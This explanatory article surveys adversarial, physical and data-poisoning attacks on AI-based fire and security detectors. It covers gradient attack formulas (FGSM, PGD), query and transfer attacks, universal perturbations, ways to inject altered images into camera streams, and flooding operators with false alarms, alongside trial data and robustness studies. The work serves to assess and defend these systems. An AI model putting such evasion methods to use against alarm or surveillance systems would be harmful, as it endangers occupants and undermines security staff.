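# Adversarial, physical and data-poisoning attacks on AI fire and security detectors

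## How AI detectors raise an alarm, and the three places where they can be attacked

Fire and security products increasingly rely on machine learning. A camera that watches a warehouse for smoke, a perimeter system that reports people after dark and a scanner that marks knives in hand luggage may all contain a neural network. Its makers set the network's internal values by training it on many labelled examples, instead of writing detection rules by hand. An AI detector is any fire or security product in which a trained model like this decides whether sensor data show an event that should raise an alarm. All detectors make mistakes, but AI detectors differ in that people can cause the mistakes deliberately, either by changing what reaches the model or by tampering with how the model was made.

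Ibrahim Daoudi of CNPP, a French body that tests and certifies fire and security equipment, sorted these weaknesses into three categories at an online conference of the European Society for Automatic Alarm Systems (EUSAS) on 16 and 17 March 2021. In an adversarial attack, the attacker modifies data just enough to mislead the model. A physical attack applies the same idea to real objects. Poisoning is a more traditional intrusion into information systems that corrupts the model or its training data.

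No slides or paper from the talk appear to be public, which leaves a summary by Euralarm, the industry's European trade association, that gives each category a sentence or two. IFSEC Insider printed it as *Benefits of Artificial Intelligence to optimising fire detection showcased at EUSAS Conference*, and TheBigRedGuide ran a longer version, which adds only that Daoudi explained all three categories. A copy from the British Fire Industry Association (FIA), *EUSAS conference shows how Artificial Intelligence can support or optimise fire detection*, is dated 14 April 2021. The summary contains no experiments and no estimate of how likely the attacks are, so evidence for and against the three categories has to come from other work.

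### The products

Video fire detectors search camera images of large spaces for smoke or flame. According to BRE, a British building-research organisation, they suit places where traditional detectors may be inappropriate, where a quicker response matters or where somebody needs to see the scene. Professional Security's *Video flame detection* lists waste-processing sites and spaces with strong airflow as places where heat and smoke detectors can perform poorly.

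The manufacturer Araani distinguishes video fire surveillance from image-based fire detection. Video fire surveillance gives an early warning where the rules require no detector, or where conventional ceiling detectors are already installed. If there are ceiling detectors, an attacker who defeats the camera must still defeat them too. Image-based fire detection can serve as the main detector, connected to the fire alarm panel. Not all video fire detectors use AI, and Araani separates those that do from those based on fixed rules.

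In security, the most common task is to recognise people or vehicles where they should not be. Face au Risque's *Spécimen 2026* (2026) reports that France's video-protection association AN2V has listed 204 possible uses of AI in video surveillance, including detecting people in forbidden zones, vehicles parked along a fence, firearms and the first flames of a fire. It also mentions face recognition at doors, where a camera at a turnstile compares a person's face with the photograph on their badge. In baggage screening, a model marks suspicious shapes in X-ray images for a human screener.

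Multi-sensor fire detectors have no camera. A conventional detector analyses each signal separately, which is why dust can set off a smoke detector. Euro Security's *Euralarm releases new white paper on fire alarm sensors* (2025) describes devices that combine several kinds of sensor to reduce such false alarms. A device can combine the signals with a fixed formula or a trained model, and only a trained model has the weaknesses that Daoudi described.

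### From the lens to the alarm panel

When someone climbs a fence in front of a camera, the sensor turns the light into numbers. A full-HD image has about 6.2 million of them, three colour values for each of its 1920 by 1080 pixels. Preprocessing compresses the image for transport, unpacks it and shrinks it to the fixed size that the network accepts. The network is typically an object detector, a model that draws boxes around the objects it finds. Each box comes with a class, such as "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score is a ranking value whose meaning varies from model to model, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that the box is right in 80% of cases.

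The software then discards every box whose score lies below a threshold and applies the site's rules. These may require a box to lie inside a marked zone or to persist over several images. The software may also suppress repeated alerts. In the French trial of AI video surveillance around the 2024 Olympic Games, the supplier to the Paris transport operator RATP set a minimum of 30 seconds between two alerts of the same kind from the same camera and zone, according to the official report, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). Any alert that passes these filters goes to an operator's screen or an alarm panel.

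This scheme works poorly for smoke, which has no firm outline to draw a box around. At the EUSAS conference, Andreas Wellhausen of Bosch presented networks that process a sequence of images instead of a single one, and a method called cell-wise classification for locating the smoke in the sequence.

A person often checks an alarm before it reaches the fire brigade. *Standards for Video-based Fire Detection*, an older article in GIT Security, describes it as standard practice for staff to check alarms from Aviotec, a video fire detector, on the live image before they go to the emergency services. This check catches false alarms, but it doesn't help when the software misses a fire.

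An adversarial attack alters the image between the sensor and the neural network, where it exists only as numbers. The attacker adds a perturbation, a calculated change to those numbers that may be too faint for an operator to notice. The path between sensor and neural network can be long. *Système vidéo IP* (2025), a template from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI for describing video systems to security evaluators, presents a model architecture in which cameras at other sites send images over a firewall-protected network to a central management site for analysis. If the camera itself runs the neural network, the whole path lies inside the camera's housing.

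A physical attack misleads the detector with a printed pattern, a shaped object or a light in the camera's view. The camera works normally and records it along with the rest of the scene. FIA's *Fact File 90 Video Fire Detectors and Detection Systems* explains that video fire detectors are hard to test because the surroundings form "an integral part of the detector". That point was about laboratories, but it also applies to attackers, because anyone who can put something in the camera's view controls part of the detector.

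Poisoning takes place before the camera has recorded anything. According to the French defence procurement agency DGA, an attacker can change the training data, their labels or the training strategy, or alter a finished model, often by adding a module. Training data can come from many sources. At the same EUSAS conference, Philip Dietrich, also of Bosch, described training smoke detectors on synthetic video, because a large synthetic collection is much easier to assemble than a real one. The manufacturer has to trust every outside source of footage, labels or ready-made models.

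### Counting errors

A missed detection is a real event that raises no alarm, and a false alarm is an alarm without a real event. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections, as an invented example shows.

A test set contains four real fires. The detector returns five boxes, with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30. The first, second and fourth boxes show real fires, the third shows a red lamp and the fifth a sunset. The detector draws no box for the remaining fire. With a threshold of 0.65, it reports two fires and the lamp, and misses two fires. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 adds a third fire and no new false alarms. Lowering it further to 0.25 adds only the sunset, which is a false alarm.

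Researchers measure how closely a predicted box matches the correct one by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the correct box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 16,000 square pixels and together cover 24,000, so the IoU is 0.67. Many tests accept a box with an IoU of at least 0.5. A shift of 50 pixels would reduce the IoU to 0.33, and such a test would then count both a missed object and a wrong box.

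Mean average precision (mAP), the standard accuracy score for object detectors, does not depend on a choice of threshold. One goes down the list of boxes from the highest score and, each time a box matches a real fire, notes what share of the boxes so far was correct. In the example that gives 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the fire without a box counts as zero. The mean of these four values, 0.69, is the average precision for the class "fire". mAP is the mean of the average precisions for all classes, and some benchmarks also average over several IoU limits.

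The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model makes the error that the attacker wants. It involves more hidden choices than mAP, although it looks simpler. For example, if three of the four fires score above the threshold of 0.50 before an attack and only one does afterwards, the attacker has suppressed two of three working detections, a success rate of 67%. If the researchers also count the fire that the detector had already missed, the rate is 75%.

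Neither number directly measures whether an alarm is raised. If an attack halved all five scores in the example, their order and therefore the mAP would stay the same, but no fire would reach the threshold any more. With video, an attack can work in most images and the alarm can still go off. A person who crosses the view in four seconds appears in 100 images at 25 images a second, so if an attack works in 90 of them, the detector still finds the person in ten. The site's rules determine whether ten detections are enough to raise an alarm, and research papers seldom model those rules.

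### What an attacker wants and what he needs

Missed detections help an intruder who wants to cross a yard unseen or an arsonist who wants the fire to grow before anyone comes. A false alarm can empty a building or draw guards to the wrong gate, and a long series of them can make operators stop believing the system. The Comité d'évaluation notes that too many false alerts lead operators to lose trust even when nobody is attacking. After an unsatisfactory first test at the 2024 film festival, the city of Cannes raised the alert threshold to relieve its staff. This was sensible, but a higher threshold also suppresses weak but genuine signals, so a flood of false alarms can lead to missed detections later. At a door with face recognition, the error useful to an attacker is a false match that opens the turnstile to a stranger.

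The categories require very different levels of access. In an adversarial attack, the attacker needs access to the camera, network or server to alter images inside the system. Someone with that access can often use cruder methods, such as cutting the feed or substituting old footage, but may prefer a small perturbation because the operator still sees a live, normal-looking picture. A physical attack requires only presence in the camera's view, but the attacker gives up control over distance, angle and light.

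To poison a detector, an attacker needs access to the supplier's data, development or updates, possibly years before the event and far from the site. The software in the French trial did not learn from the images it processed on site, so nobody could have corrupted it by staging scenes in front of the cameras. However, the suppliers improved their models in response to operators' complaints and delivered some of the improvements during the trial as updates, which could also carry a poisoned model.

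An attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as his access to the system. In a white-box attack, he knows the model's internals and can calculate which change will raise or lower a score. In a black-box attack, he sees only outputs, perhaps no more than whether an alarm sounds. He can still try a common method called transfer, in which he builds the attack on his own model and hopes it also works on the unknown one. Manufacturers rarely disclose the models in commercial detectors, so an outsider would realistically face the black-box case. An employee of the supplier, or anyone who can take a purchased unit apart, may be much closer to the white-box case.

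### Errors without an attacker

A detector that often fails on its own is easier to attack, and the attack is harder to recognise, so we first need to know how often detectors fail without interference. A French trial provides figures for this. A law of May 2023 allowed real-time analysis of surveillance images at large events until the end of March 2025, to detect eight kinds of incident. The Paris police, RATP, the railway company SNCF and the city of Cannes took part. The shares below are calculated from their counts, which the Comité d'évaluation published.

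| Operator and task | Alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, intrusion | 1,546 | 324 | 21% |
| RATP, abandoned objects | 193 | 151 | 78% |
| RATP, crowd density | 346 | 41 | 12% |
| SNCF, intrusion | 893 | 233 | 26% |
| SNCF, abandoned objects | 629 | 423 | 67% |
| Paris police, crowd density | 401 | 42 | 10% |
| Paris police, fire | 7 | 3 | 43% |

The RATP figures come from the Olympic Games, those of the Paris police from the Paralympics and those of SNCF from 56 days at six events. Each operator chose its own criteria, so comparisons are risky, but the ranking of the tasks is plausible. A person on the tracks is fairly easy to recognise on camera, while whether a bag is abandoned depends on who put it there and whether the owner is standing just outside the picture. During the Olympics, SNCF traced 94 of its 168 false alerts for abandoned objects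 to station furniture and 35 to reflections, puddles and similar effects.

Correct alerts were not always useful. Only 11 of RATP's 1,222 correct intrusion alerts mattered operationally, and the software rightly reported maintenance workers on the tracks. At the Cannes festival the system produced 37,194 alarms. Operators dealt with 25,639 of them, none of which required anyone to go and look. Face au Risque reports that Élisabeth Sellos-Cartel, who heads the interior ministry's office for video protection, told a conference in 2025 that the detections had seldom been useful because security around the Games was already at its maximum. That explains the lack of interventions well, but not the errors involving puddles.

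Fire detection and the detection of fallen people performed worst. Both products tested for fire detection raised alerts for car headlights, flashing beacons, illuminated signs and fountains at sunrise or sunset. Seven alerts from the Paris police are too few to calculate a rate, and the result should not be applied to dedicated fire products, because the tested products were general surveillance software that detected fire among other things. Dedicated products have their own tests. ISO published a specification for video fire detectors in 2017 and turned it into a full standard, ISO's *Fire detection and alarm systems* (2024), although the United Kingdom voted against the latest revision, according to FIA's *Fact File 98 Video Fire Detection Systems*. CNPP also certifies image-based smoke and flame detection, and CNPP's *Are you a manufacturer of smoke and/or flame detection systems* lists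 the 2017 specification among its references, along with an in-house method for assessing the digital risks of connected devices.

The French baseline is weakest on missed detections, the error that matters most to an intruder. To count them, someone has to watch all the footage and compare it with the alerts, which the operators rarely did. The Comité d'évaluation would have liked staff to stage intrusions, abandoned bags and small fires in front of the cameras. Some misses still came to light, as at the Cannes festival, where the weapon detector failed to report guns that police officers wore close to the body. It did better months later with cameras mounted lower. Performance also fell at night, in heavy rain and with distance, and a camera knocked out of position produced both missed detections and false alarms until someone recalibrated it.

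If an attack experiment finds that a patterned shirt hides its wearer from a detector in 60% of images, that figure means little unless the experiment also measures how often the detector misses a person in a plain shirt at the same distance and in the same light.

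## How altered input data mislead a detector

When a manufacturer trains a neural network, a number called the loss measures how far the network's answer lies from the correct one. Training adjusts the network's internal values, its weights, until the loss is small. An adversarial attack reverses this. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image until the loss is large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attack as an optimisation problem, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

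maximise L(x + r, y) over r, subject to |rᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the original image, y the correct answer, L the loss and r the perturbation, with one entry rᵢ for each pixel value. The limit ε keeps the image looking normal. If ε is 8/255, no pixel value may change by more than 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. Some researchers instead limit the overall distance between the original and altered images, or the number of pixels that change, so success rates from different papers often can't be compared.

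### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a very simple detector takes a greyscale image of 10,000 pixels as input. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel, a number from 0 to 1, by a weight and adds up the products to get a score s. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns this score into the probability that a person is in view. An image of an intruder gets a score of 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.62. The detector raises an alarm because this probability is above its threshold of 0.5.

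The weights are a mix of positive and negative, with an average size of 0.01. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 2/255 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.00008 on average, but all 10,000 together lower it by 0.01 × 2/255 × 10,000, or about 0.78. The score drops to about −0.28 and the probability to 0.43, so the alarm stays silent.

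Random noise of the same strength would hardly matter, because if each pixel were equally likely to become darker or brighter, most of the effects would cancel out. With weights of equal size, the typical shift would be about 0.008, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. A detector that copes well with grainy night images may therefore still fail against a much fainter adversarial perturbation.

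This argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They tested it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at an ε of 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range. Anyone would notice a change that large, but people could still read the digits easily.

### Following the gradient

A deep network passes the image through many layers, so no fixed weight connects a pixel to the answer. For any particular image, however, one can calculate the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if each pixel value increased slightly. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, uses the gradient once:

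r = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss and works backwards through the layers to obtain the gradient ∇ₓL. He uses only the sign of each entry, adding ε to a pixel if raising its value would increase the loss and subtracting ε if raising it would reduce the loss.

For the linear detector above, no perturbation within the limit does more damage than this one. For a deep network, the method is only an approximation, because the gradient changes as the image changes. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the method produced error rates of about 63–69% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the rate changed little as ε increased from 2 to 32 brightness steps.

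Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The step size is α. The projection Π checks every pixel value after the step, and if one has moved further than ε from the original, it moves that value back to the limit. With ten steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255, a pixel value could drift by 20 brightness steps without the projection, but with it never by more than 8. (The attacker climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative, hence the name.)

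Mądry and colleagues checked whether the attack's success depends on a lucky starting point. For several test images, they started the attack from 100,000 random points within the limit, and the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but they could not rule out rare perturbations that do far more harm. They used the attack mainly to train more resistant models, and their test images were small pictures of digits and everyday objects.

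The linear explanation accounts for why faint changes fool deep networks, why random noise does not and why a single step is often enough. Goodfellow and colleagues also used it to explain why one perturbation can fool several models, since models trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes the linear explanation as generally accepted at the time and proposes a different one.

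The linear account leaves other observations unexplained. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient of the original image, which in a linear model would lower the loss. The linear account also doesn't explain what in the image the network relies on. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes a rival account in which networks learn features that predict the right answer but are easy to alter. A faint texture that happens to accompany smoke in the training videos could be such a feature. If this account is right, a smoke detector that reacts to the texture has learned what its training rewarded, and more training of the same kind would not fix the problem.

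### Removing, adding and relabelling boxes

The models discussed so far gave each image a single label. An object detector returns a list of labelled boxes, so the attacker chooses the list he wants and reduces the loss measured against it, instead of increasing the loss measured against the correct list. An empty list hides an intruder, an extra box causes a false alarm, and changing "person" to "dog" may lead the site's rules to ignore the detection. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) used one family of attacks for all three goals against the detectors YOLOv3, SSD and Faster R-CNN.

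The goals differ in difficulty. An object detector typically considers many overlapping candidate boxes, and to hide a person, the attacker must push every candidate that covers the person below the threshold. To cause a false alarm, the attacker needs to raise only one candidate, anywhere in the image, above the threshold. To change an object's class, the attacker must lower the score of the old class and raise that of the new one in the same place.

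An attack can also target a detector's attention mechanism instead of the boxes. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack on detection transformers, a newer type of object detector. These detectors use attention to set how strongly each region of the image draws on information from other regions. In one version of the attack, the perturbation spreads the attention evenly, so every region containing an object receives the same average of the whole scene.

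The researchers altered 5,000 photographs from COCO, a standard test collection, using projected gradient descent with ten steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255. The mean average precision (mAP) of the detector DETR-R50 fell from 42.1 to 0.97 on a scale of 0 to 100. Random noise of the same strength only lowered it to 39.9. Size gave little protection, as the mAP of the largest model they tested, with over a billion weights, fell from 62.1 to 11.6.

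These are white-box results, and they do not show how an alarm system would have behaved. A low mAP can mean that the detector found nothing, which would help an intruder, or that it drew many wrong boxes, which might alert the guards.

### Attacks without the model's internals

If the manufacturer keeps the model secret, the attacker cannot calculate its gradient, but he can work by trial and error. In a query attack, he sends the model altered versions of an image and keeps the changes that move its answer towards the one he wants. Some query attacks need the model's confidence scores, and others need only its final answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier.

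In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) measured how well query attacks work against object detectors. The table shows their results for YOLOv11 with two existing methods that use its confidence scores. Square Attack faintly changes almost the whole image, while Sparse-RS strongly changes at most 0.5% of it.

| Attacker's goal | Square Attack: success | Average queries | Sparse-RS: success | Average queries |
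|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a box | 27.7% | 274 | 76.9% | 432 |
| Change the class | 5.4% | 840 | 5.6% | 930 |
| Add a box | 79.2% | 107 | 88.2% | 104 |

The order of difficulty fits the argument about candidate boxes. Sparse-RS removes boxes more often than Square Attack, but its changes are much easier to see. Its images with added boxes had an average perceptual difference score of 0.22, against 0.03 for Square Attack. RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, resisted the attacks best overall. The main tests used only images with exactly one detection, and such images will be rare in a busy station concourse.

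The team's own method first finds a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the detection, then alters only those. In 62% of cases, this set extended beyond the box, and altering only the part outside the box sometimes made the detector miss the object. The fence and ground around an intruder in a yard can therefore contribute to his detection. When the method had only boxes and labels, without scores, it still removed over 30% of detections, but finding the pixel set takes about 2,125 extra queries per image.

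These numbers apply to a single still image, and a camera delivers perhaps 25 a second. A more basic problem for an attacker who queries a detector in operation is that it responds with alarms. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) notes that query attacks are resource-intensive and easily raise alarms, which in a security product are literal alarms. Filters also slow the attacker down. If a site allows only one alert every 30 seconds, as RATP did during the Olympics, 274 responses could take more than two hours, and they would contain no scores. Query attacks therefore make most sense against a copy of the product that the attacker has bought and can test undisturbed.

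A transfer attack needs no queries to the target, because the attacker calculates the perturbation on their own model. Its success against the unknown target depends largely on how closely the two models are related. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested pairs of models with the same backbone, the part of the network that extracts visual features. An attack calculated on Faster R-CNN cut the mAP of Mask R-CNN, which traces the outlines of objects, from 19.8 to 1.5. When the attack was calculated on Mask R-CNN, the mAP of Faster R-CNN fell from 30.2 to 8.8.

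The effect weakens when the models are less closely related. Jayasundara and colleagues transferred their perturbations between two detection transformers that use different forms of attention. DINO-R50's score fell from 49.2 to 12.2, compared with 4.2 under direct attack, and DETR-R50's fell from 42.1 to 12.4, compared with 0.97. They also list earlier results for attacks calculated on other models, mostly older convolutional detectors. Those attacks lowered DINO-Swin-L's score from 56.8 to between 42 and 51, although the limit on the perturbation was twice as high.

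Printed patches show a similar pattern. In *AdvSerial* (2026), a patch made for YOLOv5 succeeded against YOLOv2 in 87% of attempts, but patches made for YOLO models succeeded against Faster R-CNN in 4–30%. Exact rankings are somewhat uncertain because few studies compare many detectors. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) attributes this to unpublished code and incompatible software.

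For a manufacturer, the choice of backbone matters most. Building a detector on a freely available backbone saves a great deal of training, but it also gives outsiders a similar model on which to develop attacks. Keeping the rest of the detector's model secret therefore protects it less than one might expect.

### Who can write to the image data

In the experiments on altered images, researchers fed the images directly to the model. On a real site, an attacker must first get the perturbation into the input stream. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues treats control over a trained model's input data as a separate capability from knowledge of the model. An attacker who knows all of a detector's weights may still be unable to alter the images it receives.

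At 25 images a second, the attacker also has only 40 milliseconds to alter each one. Ten steps of projected gradient descent require ten forward and backward passes through the network, while the detector needs only one forward pass, so the attacker would need more computing power than the detector. The attacker could avoid this with a universal perturbation, a single pattern calculated in advance that causes errors in most images. Vassilev and colleagues describe such patterns for image classifiers and report that they carry over between different networks. A universal pattern has to work for many scenes, but this would be easier with a fixed camera, whose background hardly changes.

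How hard it is to alter the video stream depends on where the neural network runs. If networked cameras send their images to a central server, an attacker can try to intercept them on the way. Cameras usually compress video before sending it, so the attacker would have to decompress the stream, add the perturbation and compress it again. Compressing it again can remove much of a faint perturbation, which consists largely of the fine detail that compression discards. If the camera also encrypts and authenticates the stream, the attacker needs the keys or control of the camera or the server.

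On-device inference runs the neural network inside the camera, so an attacker cannot alter the images as they travel over a network to the detector. He must instead control the camera's own software, and with that control he could probably suppress the alarm message directly. However, someone who buys the camera and manages to extract the model can use it to prepare a white-box attack. Placing an object in front of the lens is an easier way to deliver that attack than breaking into the software.

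Cloud analysis sends images off site through equipment that the site's owner does not control. Encryption can protect them in transit, but not against someone who has taken over the customer's gateway or a server at the provider. The model stays with the provider, which makes it harder to copy. But if anyone can buy the service, an attacker can open an account and send queries. The provider may notice this, since hundreds of nearly identical images from one customer are unusual.

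Criminals do take over input channels, as a tax fraud in Shanghai shows. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that prosecutors charged two people who had been operating since 2018. They bought personal information and high-definition face photographs on the black market and used an app to turn the photographs into videos of the faces nodding, blinking and opening their mouths. During the identity check, a specially prepared phone sent the video instead of starting its camera. The system accepted it, and the group's shell company issued fake tax invoices worth 500 million yuan, about 76 million US dollars.

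This attack replaced genuine data with false data. An adversarial attack would instead have perturbed genuine data, using pixel changes calculated to make the model misread a face. Here the system may well have recognised the face in the video correctly, but it wrongly registered the person as being in front of the camera.

The case also provides little evidence of how easily someone could take over a security camera. The fraudsters owned the phone, so the system relied on a camera they fully controlled. The camera at a turnstile or on a perimeter fence belongs to the site, and an intruder would first have to break into it or the network. The case is more comparable to a company letting employees or visitors register their faces with their own phones. Fraud with generated faces has continued, and the machine-written summary in OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity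 Fraud in China* (2026) describes a network in Qingdao that produced more than 50,000 face videos.

### Perturbation or old footage

Freezing the picture or playing an earlier recording requires no knowledge of the model, works against every detector and also hides the intruder from the guards. A perturbation requires some knowledge of the model, does not work against every detector and leaves the intruder clearly visible on the screen and in the recording, so anyone who looks at the right moment will see him.

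Real attackers seem to prefer simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector that analyses images of web pages to identify fraudulent sites. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the images instead of calculating a perturbation. They could not write to the detector's internal data, but their choice suggests that optimisation is rarely worth the effort when a cruder method works.

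Old footage can also be noticed, because the clock in the picture may be wrong, the weather may not match, and a guard who walks past the camera will not appear on the screen. These risks grow with time, so a frozen image may be enough for a five-minute burglary but hardly for suppressing detection for weeks. A universal perturbation could remain in the stream for that long while the picture stayed live. It would be most useful at a site with hundreds of cameras, where operators look at an image only after the software has reported something.

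Even there, an attacker who controls the server has simpler options. He can raise the alarm threshold, shrink the marked zone or delete alerts, and the live picture will look just as normal. A perturbation that hides an intruder is therefore attractive mainly to someone who can change the images but not the settings or alerts, and who expects nobody to be watching.

An attacker has a better reason to be subtle when he wants to cause false alarms. If he plays old footage of a fire, the operator sees flames and calls the fire brigade. If he instead adds a perturbation that makes the detector report flames, the operator sees an empty warehouse and concludes that the detector is faulty. After enough of these alarms, the site may raise the threshold, as Cannes did, or switch the detector off. Adding a box was also the easiest goal in the tests by Navaratnarajah and colleagues, and the attacker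 would not need to succeed in every image.

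## What tests on fire and smoke detectors show

Researchers developed most of the attacks described so far on photographs of people, animals and everyday objects, and few have tried them on fire or smoke. The most detailed robustness study on smoke covers wildfire cameras and tests disturbances milder than a real attack. A smaller study includes a gradient attack on a model that classifies fire images. In both cases, the models' accuracy without interference also matters, and such models often detect smoke poorly even then.

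### Why smoke is hard to learn

Smoke has no fixed shape, whereas a person's outline stays roughly constant. Its edges fade into the background and thin smoke is see-through, so two people will rarely draw the same box around a plume. *Attention-Based Spatio-Temporal Approach for Fire and Smoke Detection* (Mirrashid, Khoshbin and colleagues, 2026; first published in a journal in 2023) gives this lack of shape as one reason labelled images are hard to produce. The researchers collected more than 50,000 images and kept 3,500. The images they removed included large or irregular fires that were difficult to label, so a model trained on the rest learns from tidier fires than those fire brigades face.

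One object detector reached an accuracy of 0.92 for fire and 0.75 for smoke, and it missed a quarter of the smoke in the test images. It also raised false alarms for the sun and street lights, so its developers added a second network that checks a sequence of images. *FM-Net* describes smoke and flames as "texture-ambiguous targets". Its model reached an mAP of 63.4% at an IoU threshold of 0.5, the highest in the paper's comparison.

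Examples of smoke are also scarce. Ide and Yang (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-Based Wildfire Prediction Models*, point out that smoke is rare in space and time. A new plume fills a tiny part of a wide mountain view, and most of a camera's footage contains no smoke. Even a large set of frames may have little variety. Ide and Yang mention an earlier smoke detector whose training frames came from only 12 scenes, so the model may have had little more than 12 independent examples to learn from.

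Smoke resembles harmless things, mainly cloud and fog outdoors and steam or dust indoors. A model has to tell smoke from these by faint differences in texture, colour and position. Small changes to an image can easily blur such differences, so smoke detectors may well be more fragile than detectors of people, although nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

### Noise over the whole image

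Ide and Yang used their Wildfire Adversarial Robustness Procedure (WARP) to test two object detectors that are fast enough for live video. YOLOv8n is a small convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of pixels. RT-DETR-l is a transformer with about ten times as many weights. Both had already been trained to recognise everyday objects, and the researchers trained them further on 2,704 wildfire images, about 90% of which contained smoke. The test set was 1,661 unedited images from a network of fixed cameras, and all the images contained smoke.

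The first test covers the whole image with random noise:

x′ = (1 − a) · x + a · σ · r

In this formula, x is the original image, a is the noise level, and σ is the standard deviation of the image's own pixel values. The random values r follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The formula also darkens the image. If σ is 50 brightness steps and a is 0.210, a pixel with a value of 200 drops to 158, and the noise then typically moves it up or down by 10 steps. According to Ide and Yang, noise at this level is barely visible and looks like a slight dimming.

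They raised the noise level from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.001 and measured the mAP at each step. The gap between the two models was widest at a noise level of 0.210. The table also includes the results of the second test, described next. The table's last two rows are calculated from the published rates.

| | YOLOv8n | RT-DETR-l |
|---|---|---|
| mAP after training | 39.0 | 32.2 |
| Loss of mAP at noise level 0.210 | 50.8% | 86.5% |
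| Loss of mAP at noise level 0.400 | 89.5% | 99.2% |
| Test images with a detection, no interference | 1,496 | 1,102 |
| Test images without a detection, no interference | 165 | 559 |
| Cloud patches that removed a detection | 9 of 1,038,125 | 0 of 1,038,125 |
| Cloud patches that the model boxed as smoke | 32 of 1,038,125 | 98 of 1,038,125 |

The study averages mAP over IoU limits from 0.50 to 0.95, so a box that still lies on the smoke but fits it less tightly also lowers the score. YOLOv8n's 50.8% loss therefore does not mean that it missed half the fires. Fit was a problem from the start, since after training YOLOv8n scored 72.0 at an IoU limit of 0.50 but only 39.0 on the stricter average. An alarm needs only a rough box, but the study does not report how many images lost their detection altogether under noise.

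The example images suggest that the two models failed in different ways. YOLOv8n reported only clearly white smoke, which in practice delays the alarm. RT-DETR-l began to detect smoke in plain sky. In one image with noise, it drew a false box with a confidence score of 0.59 where YOLOv8n reported nothing. These are single examples, and the test set has no smoke-free images, so the study cannot give a false alarm rate for either model.

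The study compares only one model of each kind, and they differ in size and training as well as in design, so it doesn't show that transformers in general are worse at handling noise. Ide and Yang note that earlier studies on large datasets found transformers better at it, and they suspect that the shortage of smoke images explains the difference. The training images were also cropped and enlarged around the smoke, whereas the test images show the full view. RT-DETR-l missed a third of the test images even without added noise, so it was probably poorly prepared for small, distant plumes.

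The losses in WARP are surprisingly large for random noise. DETR-R50 lost only about 5% of its mAP under the random noise that Jayasundara and colleagues tested. In WARP, the noise is somewhat stronger, the targets are fainter and the image also gets darker. Ide and Yang did not test darkening and noise separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

Despite its name, WARP uses random noise and does not search for the most damaging perturbation, as a gradient-based attacker would. Its results therefore measure robustness to disturbances such as rain on the lens or a poor connection. An attacker allowed changes of the same size could do at least this much damage, and possibly more, since they could always choose the same noise.

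### A small cloud in 625 places

For the second test, Ide and Yang pasted a small picture of a white cloud into the images. They divided each image into a 25-by-25 grid and put the cloud into one cell at a time, which made 625 versions of each image and 1,038,125 in total. The cloud measured 25 by 25 pixels, about 0.15% of an image at the usual input size of 640 by 640.

They counted an image as detected if the model drew at least one box anywhere in it. From this they calculated two "flip" rates for each image:

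- α is the share of the 625 positions at which the cloud makes the model lose smoke that it had detected.
- β is the share of positions at which the cloud makes the model report smoke in an image where it had previously found none.

Averaged over all test images, α was 0.00000867 for YOLOv8n and 0 for RT-DETR-l, so the cloud almost never hid smoke. The average β was 0.495 for YOLOv8n and 0.337 for RT-DETR-l. Because every test image contains smoke, β describes missed smoke that became a "detection" once a cloud was in the image.

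The paper's discussion reverses these results. It states that a single cloud patch easily flips a correct smoke detection, with probabilities of about 50% and 34%, and that both models are very robust when they report no smoke. By the paper's own definitions, those probabilities apply when the models report no smoke, and the models are very robust when they correctly detect it. For YOLOv8n, a tiny cloud patch hid the smoke in only nine of more than a million cases.

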